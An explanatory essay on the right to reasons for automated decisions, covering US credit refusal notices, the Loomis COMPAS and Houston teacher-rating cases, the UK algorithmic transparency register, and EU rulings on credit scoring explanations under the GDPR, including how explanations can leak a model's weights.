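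The notices may still become less useful for fighting discrimination. Suppose a lender awards points for years at the same address, and this causes it to refuse a much larger share of applicants of one national origin. Before July, applicants whose letters mentioned "length of residence" could have used them with statistics on other applicants to argue that the lender could predict repayment just as well without this factor. Under the new wording, they would have to prove that the lender intended to discriminate, and a letter that names a factor is poor evidence of why the lender chose it.

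The bureau argues that the text of the Act doesn't support disparate-impact claims. The NCLC replies that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, a phrase that the Supreme Court had already interpreted to cover disparate impact in employment law. It adds that Congress has amended the Act several times without objecting to the old rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the amendments, and courts don't have to accept the bureau's reading.

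Federal enforcement changed before the rule did. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau told Congress in spring 2026 that it had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement. Applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and over other credit under the laws of some states, including New York.

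### The Apple Card complaints

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. The bank decided who got a card and on what terms. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders then reported a similar gap between his terms and his wife's.

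The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that men and women with equivalent credit records had similar results. It found no evidence of intentional discrimination or disparate impact.

The department also asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. The bank could do so in every case, citing factors such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. Many couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same terms, but their credit records often differed because only one spouse was on the mortgage, or because one had several credit cards and the other had just one.

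The bank had reasons, and the regulator accepted them, but the customers hadn't received an explanation that made sense to them. This was partly because of a gap in the law. As the department notes, lenders have to explain refusals, but not the limit or interest rate on credit they grant. The entrepreneur's wife had been offered a card, so the bank didn't owe her a statement of reasons. ECOA also treats it as a refusal when a lender won't lend substantially the amount requested, but this probably doesn't help someone who applies for a card without asking for a particular limit.

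The bank also made new customers wait six months before appealing their terms. Within days of the publicity, it dropped the waiting period, reviewed the two women's files and raised their limits to match their husbands'. The department thought customers would have felt more fairly treated if reviews had been quicker from the start.

In June 2020 Apple and the bank introduced Path to Apple Card, a programme for some of the people they had refused. Participants get step-by-step instructions, such as paying on time or reducing their card debt, and the bank approves them if they complete the steps. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved, and almost a third of applicants were on track to be approved within weeks. Without a comparison group, it isn't clear how many would have improved their credit anyway. But the programme gave people a goal and promised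 them approval for reaching it, and a refusal notice doesn't have to do either.

### Whether the notices help

The case for the notices is strongest when the reason is a fact the applicant can check, such as a missed payment. Errors in credit reports are common enough to matter. The New York report cites a 2013 study in which the Federal Trade Commission found that 5% of consumers' credit reports contained errors serious enough to raise the cost of borrowing. A 2004 study by public interest groups found that 25% of reports contained errors that would lead to a refusal. These figures are too far apart for either to be more than a rough guide, but even 5% would mean that many people pay more for credit, or fail to get it, because of someone else's mistake.

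These figures measure errors, not how many people discover one through a refusal notice and get it corrected. That number would be much better evidence of whether the notices work, but the New York report doesn't give it. The report does quote the writer Cathy O'Neil, who describes the correction process as "slow to the point of tortuous", so an error can still be hard to fix after a notice reveals it.

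The evidence that people learn about credit from notices is weaker. Almost everyone who complained to the New York regulator believed that their credit score should have earned them a card or better terms, but they had very different ideas of what the score was based on. Most had obtained credit before. If the system confused them, someone applying for the first time probably won't learn much from a few words on a form. The complainants weren't a representative sample, though, and many had received a card and therefore no notice.

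The rules give some support to critics who regard the notices as boilerplate, because a lender can tick up to four boxes from a standard list without saying how much each factor mattered or what would have been enough for approval. The bureau's 2023 circular suggests that the bureau was worried about lenders choosing vague or inaccurate reasons, although it didn't report how often this happened.

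Short reasons work reasonably well for traditional credit data, because most people can guess that missing payments is bad and that a longer time at one address is good. Such reasons are much less informative for the unusual data that a machine-learning model might use. An applicant who reads "age of automobile" can check the car's age but can't tell whether the lender would have preferred an older or a newer one.

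Requiring lenders to state the comparison group, and whether the applicant was above or below it on each factor, would fix some of the problems with these reasons with little downside. "More missed payments than applicants who narrowly passed" is still short, and it doesn't reveal the weights or the pass mark. Applicants would also learn why another lender, or the same lender using a different method, might give a completely different list.

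## Secret scores in a criminal court and a school district

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states and their public bodies from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. In two cases, people argued that officials had broken this rule by relying on scores calculated with a company's secret formula. A convicted man in Wisconsin lost, while teachers in Houston won on the main point.

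### A risk score at sentencing

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, software that Northpointe (now Equivant) had built to help corrections staff plan supervision and treatment. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to rate the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Loomis scored as high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned this when refusing probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

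Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his due process right to be sentenced on accurate information, because he could not check the score. He also objected that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his past, including his number of arrests (12). He could also read Northpointe's guide, which explained that the scores depended largely on criminal history. He couldn't see how much each answer counted or how the software combined them. Neither side could describe for certain how the software used sex. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared men with other men. The court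 accepted either use because men reoffend more often.

The court gave two main reasons for allowing the score. The first was that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could dispute any wrong answers in it. The second was that the score hadn't decided the sentence, since the judge said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. That statement is weak evidence, because the judge made it after Loomis had challenged the sentence. But Loomis's lawyer conceded that he wouldn't have contested the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

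Wisconsin judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also can't be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely stay in the community, and judges must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any background report with COMPAS scores must warn the judge in writing that:

- the company has kept secret how the software weighs factors and calculates scores
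- the scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk
- the software compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring
- Northpointe developed it for corrections departments and not for sentencing

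These warnings give judges reasons for caution but don't help them work out whether a particular defendant's score is too high. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, and the justices then repeatedly asked the lawyers how the tool worked but received few answers. In June 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

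### The Houston teachers

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with software from the company SAS. The software compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A teacher who scored below −2 was rated "well below" expected growth, the worst rating. For example, with a standard error of 1.5, a difference of −3.00 gives a score of −2.00 and a rating of "below", while a difference of −3.03 gives −2.02 and a rating of "well below".

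The district labeled teachers with the worst rating ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15% of them. In 2012 it also made low scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued.

Public school teachers in Texas who face dismissal have a right to know the cause in enough detail to show any error. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017), Judge Stephen Smith found that the teachers couldn't check their scores for errors. SAS withheld its scoring formulas and code even from the district, which never audited the scores. Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of their students, but not all the test results used in the calculation. Their expert had far more access to the code than any teacher and still couldn't reproduce the scores.

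Since each score depended on other teachers' students, a teacher would have needed everyone's data to check it. The district told teachers that it couldn't correct an error in one score without paying SAS to repeat the analysis for the whole district, which might change all the other teachers' scores.

Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who were fired after positive drug tests. An appeals court overturned their dismissals because the urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested. Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because drug tests are widely accepted, while experts disagreed about whether the SAS method measured good teaching.

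The district objected that the Constitution doesn't entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed, but he didn't think the district could violate its employees' rights to protect those secrets. If the secrecy was incompatible with those rights, the remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

The teachers lost their other claims, including one that using the scores at all was irrational. Smith wrote that governments may use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. Smith ruled only that teachers had no meaningful way to find out whether their scores were wrong.

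He refused the district's request to dismiss the due process claim without a trial, and the two sides then settled. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to fire teachers over these scores as long as the teachers couldn't independently test or challenge the scores. It also agreed to set up a panel on teacher appraisal and pay $237,000 in legal costs. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

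### Why the outcomes differed

Houston had made the score part of its dismissal policy, whereas the Wisconsin judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the difference is smaller than it appears from the two rulings, because most of Houston's lowest-rated teachers kept their jobs. Only 20% to 25% of them left in each of the three years for which Smith gave figures, far short of the district's 85% goal.

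The Wisconsin court's distinction is also hard to enforce. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack explained that judges may consider a COMPAS score but not rely on it. Only the judge knows which happened. There is little point in showing judges a score unless it sometimes affects sentences, and if it does, defendants have good reason to want to examine it.

Loomis could check more of the inputs than the teachers could, but he still couldn't check whether his score was calculated correctly. Smith considered a score accurate if properly working software had applied the vendor's formula to the right data, and Loomis could verify only the data. Rebecca Wexler's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes a New York prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, who found a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment after a parole board refused to release him. Because the weights were secret, he couldn't show how much the mistake had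 affected his score.

Existing law explains more of the difference in outcomes than the stakes do, since Loomis faced prison and the teachers faced losing their jobs. Judges have wide discretion at sentencing, where the usual rules of evidence don't apply, while the teachers already had a specific right to enough detail to find errors. The teachers also wanted to stop the district from using the scores in future, so they needed to show only a realistic threat to their jobs, whereas Loomis wanted the court to undo a sentence he might have received anyway.

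### Whether secrecy buys accuracy

When the court decided Loomis's case, Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model with four inputs (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. The study was evidence that COMPAS lacked the large advantage in prediction over a public formula that might give a public body good reason to accept a secret one.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, tested an even simpler model. It predicted who would reoffend within two years, using records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected on about 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Dressel and Farid also asked 400 online workers to predict the same outcome for a sample of 1,000 of these people. Each worker read 50 short descriptions that gave the person's age, sex and criminal record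 but not their race, and learned after each answer whether it was right.

| Method | Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---:|
| COMPAS | Criminal file and interview | 65% |
| Simple formula | Age and number of previous convictions | 67% |
| Typical online worker | Short description | 63% |
| Majority vote of 20 workers | Short description | 67% |

About 45% of the people in the records reoffended, so predicting that no one would reoffend would have been right about 55% of the time. None of the four methods was much more accurate.

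Equivant replied that Dressel and Farid had exaggerated the tool's complexity by mentioning its 137 questionnaire items, because the risk score used only six inputs. It also argued that their results confirmed COMPAS met the usual accuracy standard for such tools. But if the score uses only six inputs, it is even less clear what a court gains by accepting the secrecy.

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) questioned the comparison with people. Repeating the experiment under similar conditions gave nearly the same results, but statistical models predicted better than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants weren't told after each answer whether it was right, and judges rarely get such immediate feedback. These findings are a good argument for using a formula, but not for keeping it secret.

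The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for models that people can read. With Elaine Angelino and other colleagues, she searched the Florida data for the best short list of rules in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2018). The resulting model was about as accurate as COMPAS:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict another arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict another arrest.
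3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict another arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The first rule would label a 19-year-old man with no criminal record as likely to be arrested again. Many people would find this unfair, but a defendant could at least see and challenge the rule, whereas Loomis could only guess how COMPAS used his sex.

There is little sign that secret formulas predict reoffending more accurately than readable ones, although much of the evidence comes from one Florida county. These studies didn't test teacher ratings. To check their scores, teachers in Houston would have needed other people's test results as well as a readable formula.

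### Inspection in confidence

A court can let one side's experts inspect secret material under a protective order, which forbids them to pass it on. In 2016, the judge in *United States v. Johnson*, a federal case in New York, ordered the city's crime laboratory to show the defence the source code of its DNA software. The defence's expert found that the program left out some data in a way the laboratory hadn't disclosed. The protective order stopped him from telling other defendants until the judge lifted it in 2017, at ProPublica's request. Inspection also takes money and expertise, and in Houston even an expert with access to some of the code couldn't reproduce the scores.

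Spain's Supreme Court ordered wider disclosure in September 2025. It ruled that Civio, which campaigns for open government, should have the source code for BOSCO, the program the government uses to decide who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. The government had objected on grounds of intellectual property and security. The ruling is less helpful to someone who wants a private supplier's code, because BOSCO was the government's own software. European courts have dealt with companies' secrets under data protection law.

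### The UK's public register

A register can inform people about a system before any dispute begins. The UK government introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in 2021 and made it compulsory for central government departments in 2024. Data in government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021) describes the original fields, which come in two tiers:

- Tier 1 is a short, simple explanation of how and why an organisation uses the tool, and how to find out more.
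- Tier 2 covers who is responsible for the tool, how it works, its role in decisions and human oversight, its data, and its risks and impact assessments.

The government has since revised the form but kept the two tiers. In 2024 it grouped the fields on models and datasets to make them more like model and dataset cards, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024).

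The duty covers departments and those public agencies that provide frontline services or deal directly with the public. They must record tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, as the minister Feryal Clark (2025) explained in *Public Sector*, a written answer to Parliament. She said in July 2025 that over 70 records had been published. That November another minister, Ian Murray (2025), gave the number as "over 36" in an answer also titled *Public Sector*, but his figure was probably outdated. In February 2026 the government was still extending the scheme in phases and adding records.

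The register, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, listed 50 tools on its first page in November 2026. Many are chatbots, search tools or drafting aids that are unlikely to make anyone lose a job or a benefit. A few matter more, such as a fraud check on advance payments of Universal Credit (the main welfare benefit), online tests for job applicants, and tools that assess the risk of reoffending for people supervised by the prison and probation service. These reoffending tools are the closest British equivalent of COMPAS.

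Someone in Loomis's position could learn from such a record that the tool exists and what it is for, but not how it produced their own score. The record may also omit the formula. Suppliers must provide enough information for the record, but Murray mentioned exemptions for commercial sensitivity. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows organisations to withhold information to protect law enforcement or prevent people from gaming the tool.

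Some important users of algorithms don't have to publish records. During a House of Lords debate on the *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*, a speaker complained that the standard left out local councils and police forces. The consultancy Handley Gill told Parliament that some required records were late or missing. The United States has had similar trouble with its federal inventories of AI systems. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) found that the Department of Homeland Security had failed to meet even the government's minimal standards.

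Few members of the public are likely to look for these records. The Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* reports that people still liked having them available, mainly so that specialists could examine them on the public's behalf. This is a reasonable role for a register, but only if it gives specialists enough detail to find problems.

### The parliamentary committee's proposals

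The Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed much broader duties on 14 September 2026. It concluded that people in the UK may be unable to get a remedy for a wrong decision, because they don't know enough about how organisations use AI and lack effective ways to challenge the results. The committee also found that regulators have no power to test systems before release or to block dangerous ones (UK Parliament, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

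Its 20 recommendations include a dedicated AI law and a single independent regulator. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Organisations would have to disclose when they use AI that significantly affects people and give "a full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for", as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*. This explanation would cover the system's purpose, so the requirement wouldn't by itself entitle a person to the reasons for their own result.

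The committee also wants stronger rules on automated decisions in UK data protection law. It doesn't think having a person in the process is enough to count as meaningful human involvement. The Wisconsin court, by contrast, relied heavily on the judge's discretion as a safeguard, even though the judge knew no more about the formula than Loomis did.

The government had two months to respond. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

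## A refused phone contract in Austria and the right to an explanation

Since 1977, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. In the European Union, lawyers argued for years about whether people had a comparable right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data there since 2018. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), largely settled the argument in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month.

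### The dispute over the text

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) quotes the provisions that lawyers disagreed about. These provisions impose duties on a "controller", an organisation that decides why and how to use someone's data, such as a lender or a credit bureau.

| Provision | Contents |
|---|---|
| Article 13 | A controller that collects data from a person must disclose any automated decision-making and give "meaningful information about the logic involved", its significance and its expected consequences |
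| Article 14 | The same duty when the data come from somewhere else |
| Article 15 | A right to the same information on request, and to a copy of the data |
| Article 22 | A right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In cases of contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision |
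| Recital 71 (in the preamble) | Safeguards should include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" |

Only the recital mentions an explanation, and a recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't itself create duties. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi (2017) therefore argued that the regulation contains no such right, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. The European Parliament had proposed putting the right in a binding article, but the final text kept it only in the preamble. They also noted that Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to provide the information when they obtain the data, usually before they have decided anything, so they can only describe the system in general. Article 15 uses the same words and, in their view, should mean the same. On this reading, the lender in the loan example could send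 every applicant the same paragraph, saying that it uses income, missed payments, recent credit applications and length of residence to predict repayment.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles (2017) disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is meaningful only if it helps the person who receives it, who is usually not an expert, use rights such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that anyone could separate the system from the decision so neatly. Someone who knew the whole loan formula and the applicant's four facts could work out the score of 300 and see where it came from.

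Wachter and colleagues better explained how the text came about. But Selbst and Powles made more sense of Article 22, because applicants can do little to contest a refusal if the only explanation they get is a paragraph sent to every applicant.

### A contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (then called Bisnode) had rated her credit as too poor. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that because of trade secrecy it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

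The company had given CK little more than a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient, and its decision became final. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, declined to do so. It considered that the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing new since the ruling. CK then went to court herself to have the decision enforced.

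The Vienna court that heard this second case had to work out exactly what the company owed her, so it appointed an expert. The expert thought CK needed at least:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether its account was true. She had good reason to check, because the information she had received suggested that her credit was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

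The Vienna court referred six questions to the CJEU. It mainly asked how detailed information must be to count as meaningful, whether CK had to be able to verify it, and what should happen if a full answer contained trade secrets or other people's data. It also asked about an Austrian law that generally denied people access to their data when this would reveal a trade secret.

### When a score is itself the decision

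The CJEU paused CK's case while it dealt with one about SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau. That case began when a bank refused a woman a €5,000 loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. Article 22 applies only to a "decision", and a credit bureau can argue that it only supplies a number and the bank decides. The bank often can't explain the number, because it doesn't know how the bureau calculated it. Blasek (2025) notes that this could leave a gap in legal protection for a person dealing with both.

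The CJEU closed this gap on 7 December 2023 by ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score to make, carry out or end a contract. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes this as a broad reading of "solely" automated, and the German consumer federation vzbv (2026) thinks the ruling greatly strengthened consumers' rights. The ruling meant that the credit bureau itself could owe CK an explanation.

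A lender that refuses everyone with a score below 350 clearly draws strongly on the score. It is less clear whether a lender that also uses its own interviews and checks does so. Two courts considered this question in 2026, and both made the right to an explanation harder to use.

In June, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled on a request from someone whose score a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019. A poor score could lead the company's software to refuse payment by invoice or instalments. A lower court had treated this possibility as enough to entitle the person to an explanation. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling because the lower court hadn't established whether the company had made such a decision about this person, or what effect it had.

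Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four similar cases on 21 October. Schebitz (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Auskunft* that SCHUFA had already given the plaintiffs tables of their recent scores, with the estimated probability that they would pay and the default risk attached to each type of data. The plaintiffs wanted to know how SCHUFA calculated the scores. Their right to this information depends on how heavily a company relied on the score when deciding about a contract, according to Nicolas (2026) in *SCHUFA-Urteil*. The court partly overturned the earlier judgments, and n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the cases will return to Dresden for a new hearing. SCHUFA doesn't have to disclose anything more for now, but Hesse (2026) reports in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that the court strengthened consumers' position on proof.

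Both courts followed the text of the GDPR closely, which ties this information to automated decisions. But the best evidence of how a lender used a score is in the lender's files. An applicant who can't get that evidence may never get to argue about what a good explanation contains, so the rules on proof could matter a great deal.

### What the Court required

The CJEU ruled on CK's case on 27 February 2025. It found that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making works and of its result in their own case. The judges reasoned mainly from the purpose of Article 15. People can't properly contest a decision under Article 22 if they don't understand the reasons for it. The ruling is much closer to Selbst and Powles's position than to that of Wachter and colleagues.

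The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that she can understand which of her data it used. It must do so even if the calculation is complicated. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a CJEU press release with no legal force, adds that she should be able to understand how the company used the data.

The judges held that a company doesn't comply by merely handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. This was a partial win for the credit bureau, since the Vienna expert had wanted the formula and the intervals. The ruling also prevents a company from giving an applicant mathematics they can't follow in place of an explanation.

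The information CK had received also didn't match the outcome. The CJEU held that people can check their data through the general right of access in Article 15, which applies even without an automated decision. If the company had prepared a different profile for the phone operator, CK could demand to see it. The company would also have to explain why that profile was so much worse than the result it had given her.

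If a loan applicant's file wrongly records a missed payment, the general right of access may be more useful than the right to an explanation. The applicant could find the wrong entry even if the lender left it out of the explanation.

### Several true answers

For credit profiles like CK's, the judges suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation. The refused loan applicant has an income of 30 thousand, one missed payment, two recent credit applications and two years at the same address, which produces a score of 300 against a pass mark of 350. Here is how some changes would affect the score:

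| Change | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Income of 55 thousand | 300 + 110 − 40 − 30 + 10 | 350 | Pass |
| Twelve years at the address | 300 + 60 − 40 − 30 + 60 | 350 | Pass |
| No missed payment and one application fewer | 300 + 60 − 0 − 15 + 10 | 355 | Pass |
| No missed payment | 300 + 60 − 0 − 30 + 10 | 340 | Refusal |
| No recent applications | 300 + 60 − 40 − 0 + 10 | 330 | Refusal |

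The lender could truthfully give any of the first three changes as its answer. As with the reasons in an American refusal letter, its choice affects whether the applicant tries to earn more or checks the payment record. The judges didn't say which changes a company should mention, so a lender that wanted to avoid arguments about its records could always mention only income.

Requiring the lender to give the smallest change wouldn't solve this, because there is no natural way to compare 25 thousand in extra income with ten more years at an address. The lender could scale each change by how much applicants usually differ on that factor, but it would still be choosing the scale. It would be better to require several counterfactuals, including at least one for each factor that lowered the score. Changes that wouldn't lead to approval are informative too, since the applicant would learn from them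 that correcting the missed payment alone wouldn't be enough.

Sometimes the most useful counterfactual involves something the person can't change. The Vienna expert listed date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data in CK's profile. If the company told her that she would have passed the assessment if she were a man, that wouldn't help her get the contract next time, but it would give her a strong reason to contest the refusal.

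### Who decides what stays secret

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy to keep its answer short. The CJEU didn't abolish this defence, but it took the final decision away from the company. The procedure works as follows:

1. A company that believes a full answer contains trade secrets or other people's data gives the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court.
2. The authority or court weighs the person's right to an explanation against the interests of the company or the other people.
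3. It decides how much the person may see. This can be all of the material or part of it, as far as the person needs it to exercise their rights.

The balancing can't leave the person with no information. It also has to happen case by case, so Austria couldn't keep a law that generally excluded access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

EU law treats information as a trade secret only if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Some of what companies withhold would fail this test. A lender can hardly claim that the relevance of missed payments is secret, but the figure of 40 points may well be. The authority could therefore let the lender withhold the figure but require it to disclose that missed payments lowered the score the most.

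This procedure is stricter than the one in Loomis, where the Wisconsin court accepted the score without seeing how COMPAS weighed its inputs. But the authority needs someone who can read a scoring model, and CK can't point out a mistake in material she isn't allowed to see. The Vienna court had asked what CK should receive if only a judge or official saw the secret part, and suggested that she at least learn the inputs and their influence on her rating. The CJEU set no such minimum and left what she receives to be decided when the interests are balanced.

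The Vienna court had also looked at the EU's directive on trade secrets. In lawsuits over the misuse of a secret, the directive lets judges restrict access to documents, but at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers must be able to see them. A similar rule for disputes about explanations would let CK's lawyer or expert check the company's account without making it public.

### What an explanation can give away

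Companies have some reason to worry about disclosing even a little information. The loan formula contains five numbers that an outsider doesn't know: the starting value of 300 and the four weights. Suppose five applicants compare their data and exact scores.

| Applicant | Income (thousands) | Missed payments | Recent applications | Years at address | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 30 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 300 |
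| B | 31 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 302 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 340 |
| D | 30 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 315 |
| E | 30 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 305 |

A and B differ only in income, so an extra thousand must be worth 2 points. Comparing A with C, D and E gives 40 points for a missed payment, 15 for an application and 5 for a year. Subtracting these from A's score leaves the starting value of 300. Real applicants wouldn't differ so neatly, but each one still supplies an equation, and five equations are enough to find five unknown numbers if the applicants are suitably different. For example, five people who had all missed exactly one payment couldn't work out how many points a missed payment takes off.

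Counterfactual explanations can reveal almost as much without disclosing any scores. Suppose the lender tells applicant A that each of these changes would have been just enough to pass:

- an income of 55 thousand
- twelve years at the address
- no missed payment and an income of 35 thousand
- no recent applications and an income of 40 thousand

The first two statements show that ten years at an address count as much as 25 thousand in income, so one year counts as much as 2.5 thousand. By the same reasoning, a missed payment cancels out 20 thousand in income, and each recent application cancels out 7.5 thousand. A competitor that knew the formula was a simple sum could use these four statements to copy every decision the lender makes.

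Researchers have copied much more complicated models. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2019) studied explanations that show how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input. They proved that these explanations are enough to reconstruct a simple type of neural network, and that the number of requests needed doesn't grow with the number of inputs. In their experiments, copying a model this way took far fewer requests than copying it from its predictions alone. Ulrich Aïvodji, Alexandre Bolot and Sébastien Gambs (2020) used counterfactuals to train copies that closely matched the original models in *Model Extraction from Counterfactual Explanations*.

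Explanations can also reveal whose data a developer used for training. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick (2021) found that some feature attributions help an outsider guess whether a particular record was in the training data. For a loan model, this could reveal that someone had borrowed from the lender before. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, by Martin Pawelczyk, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Seth Neel (2023), reports a similar risk for counterfactuals. A model is often more confident about cases it learned from than about new ones, so the size of the change needed to reverse a result can hint at whether a case was in the training data.

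These attacks usually need many explanations, often for cases the attacker has made up. Someone using Article 15 gets only one answer, about their own data, and SCHUFA's scoring could draw on more than 250 factors, so that answer reveals very little. A website that instantly explains the result for any data a visitor enters is much riskier, and an authority weighing a claim of secrecy should treat the website and the single answer differently. Companies can also reduce the risk by rounding, for example by saying an income "in the mid-50s" would have been enough, though this makes the explanation harder to check.

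### The Wiesbaden ruling on SCHUFA

The woman whose case led to the 2023 judgment got a ruling from the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden on 19 November 2025, more than seven years after the bank refused her the loan. SCHUFA had given the bank a score of 85.96%, from a model made for that bank's higher-risk loans. The bank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no record of payment problems and she had kept up with a mortgage. When she asked why, SCHUFA sent her general information about the data it uses and refused to disclose the calculation. The regional data protection authority thought this was enough.

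The court disagreed and applied the CJEU's judgment in CK's case. As PPC Land reports, SCHUFA has to tell her:

- which types of her data it actually used, and whether they included her neighbourhood
- why those data help to predict whether someone will repay
- which factors affected her score, starting with the most influential
- how changes to individual data would alter the score
- why 85.96% counted as a significantly increased to high risk

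SCHUFA can still keep its formula, the exact weights and the make-up of its comparison groups secret. It can keep these secret with a complex model, but in a simple sum like the loan formula, the effect of a change is the same number as the weight. If a lender tells an applicant that one fewer missed payment would add 40 points, it has disclosed the weight. To keep the weight secret, the lender would have to describe the effect more vaguely or ask the authority to decide.

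The bank had argued that it considered many things besides the score, including income and debts. The court still found that the bank relied on the score enough for Article 22 to apply, partly because the bank had commissioned its own model. The ruling makes it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by adding a few other checks.

SCHUFA's own plans weakened its case for secrecy. In April 2025 it had announced a new score based on twelve criteria, with published points for each that people could add up themselves. The judges saw no plausible reason to hide the details of the old score when SCHUFA had promised to publish those of the new one. In 2014, by contrast, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had protected the score formula as a trade secret, as Blasek recounts.

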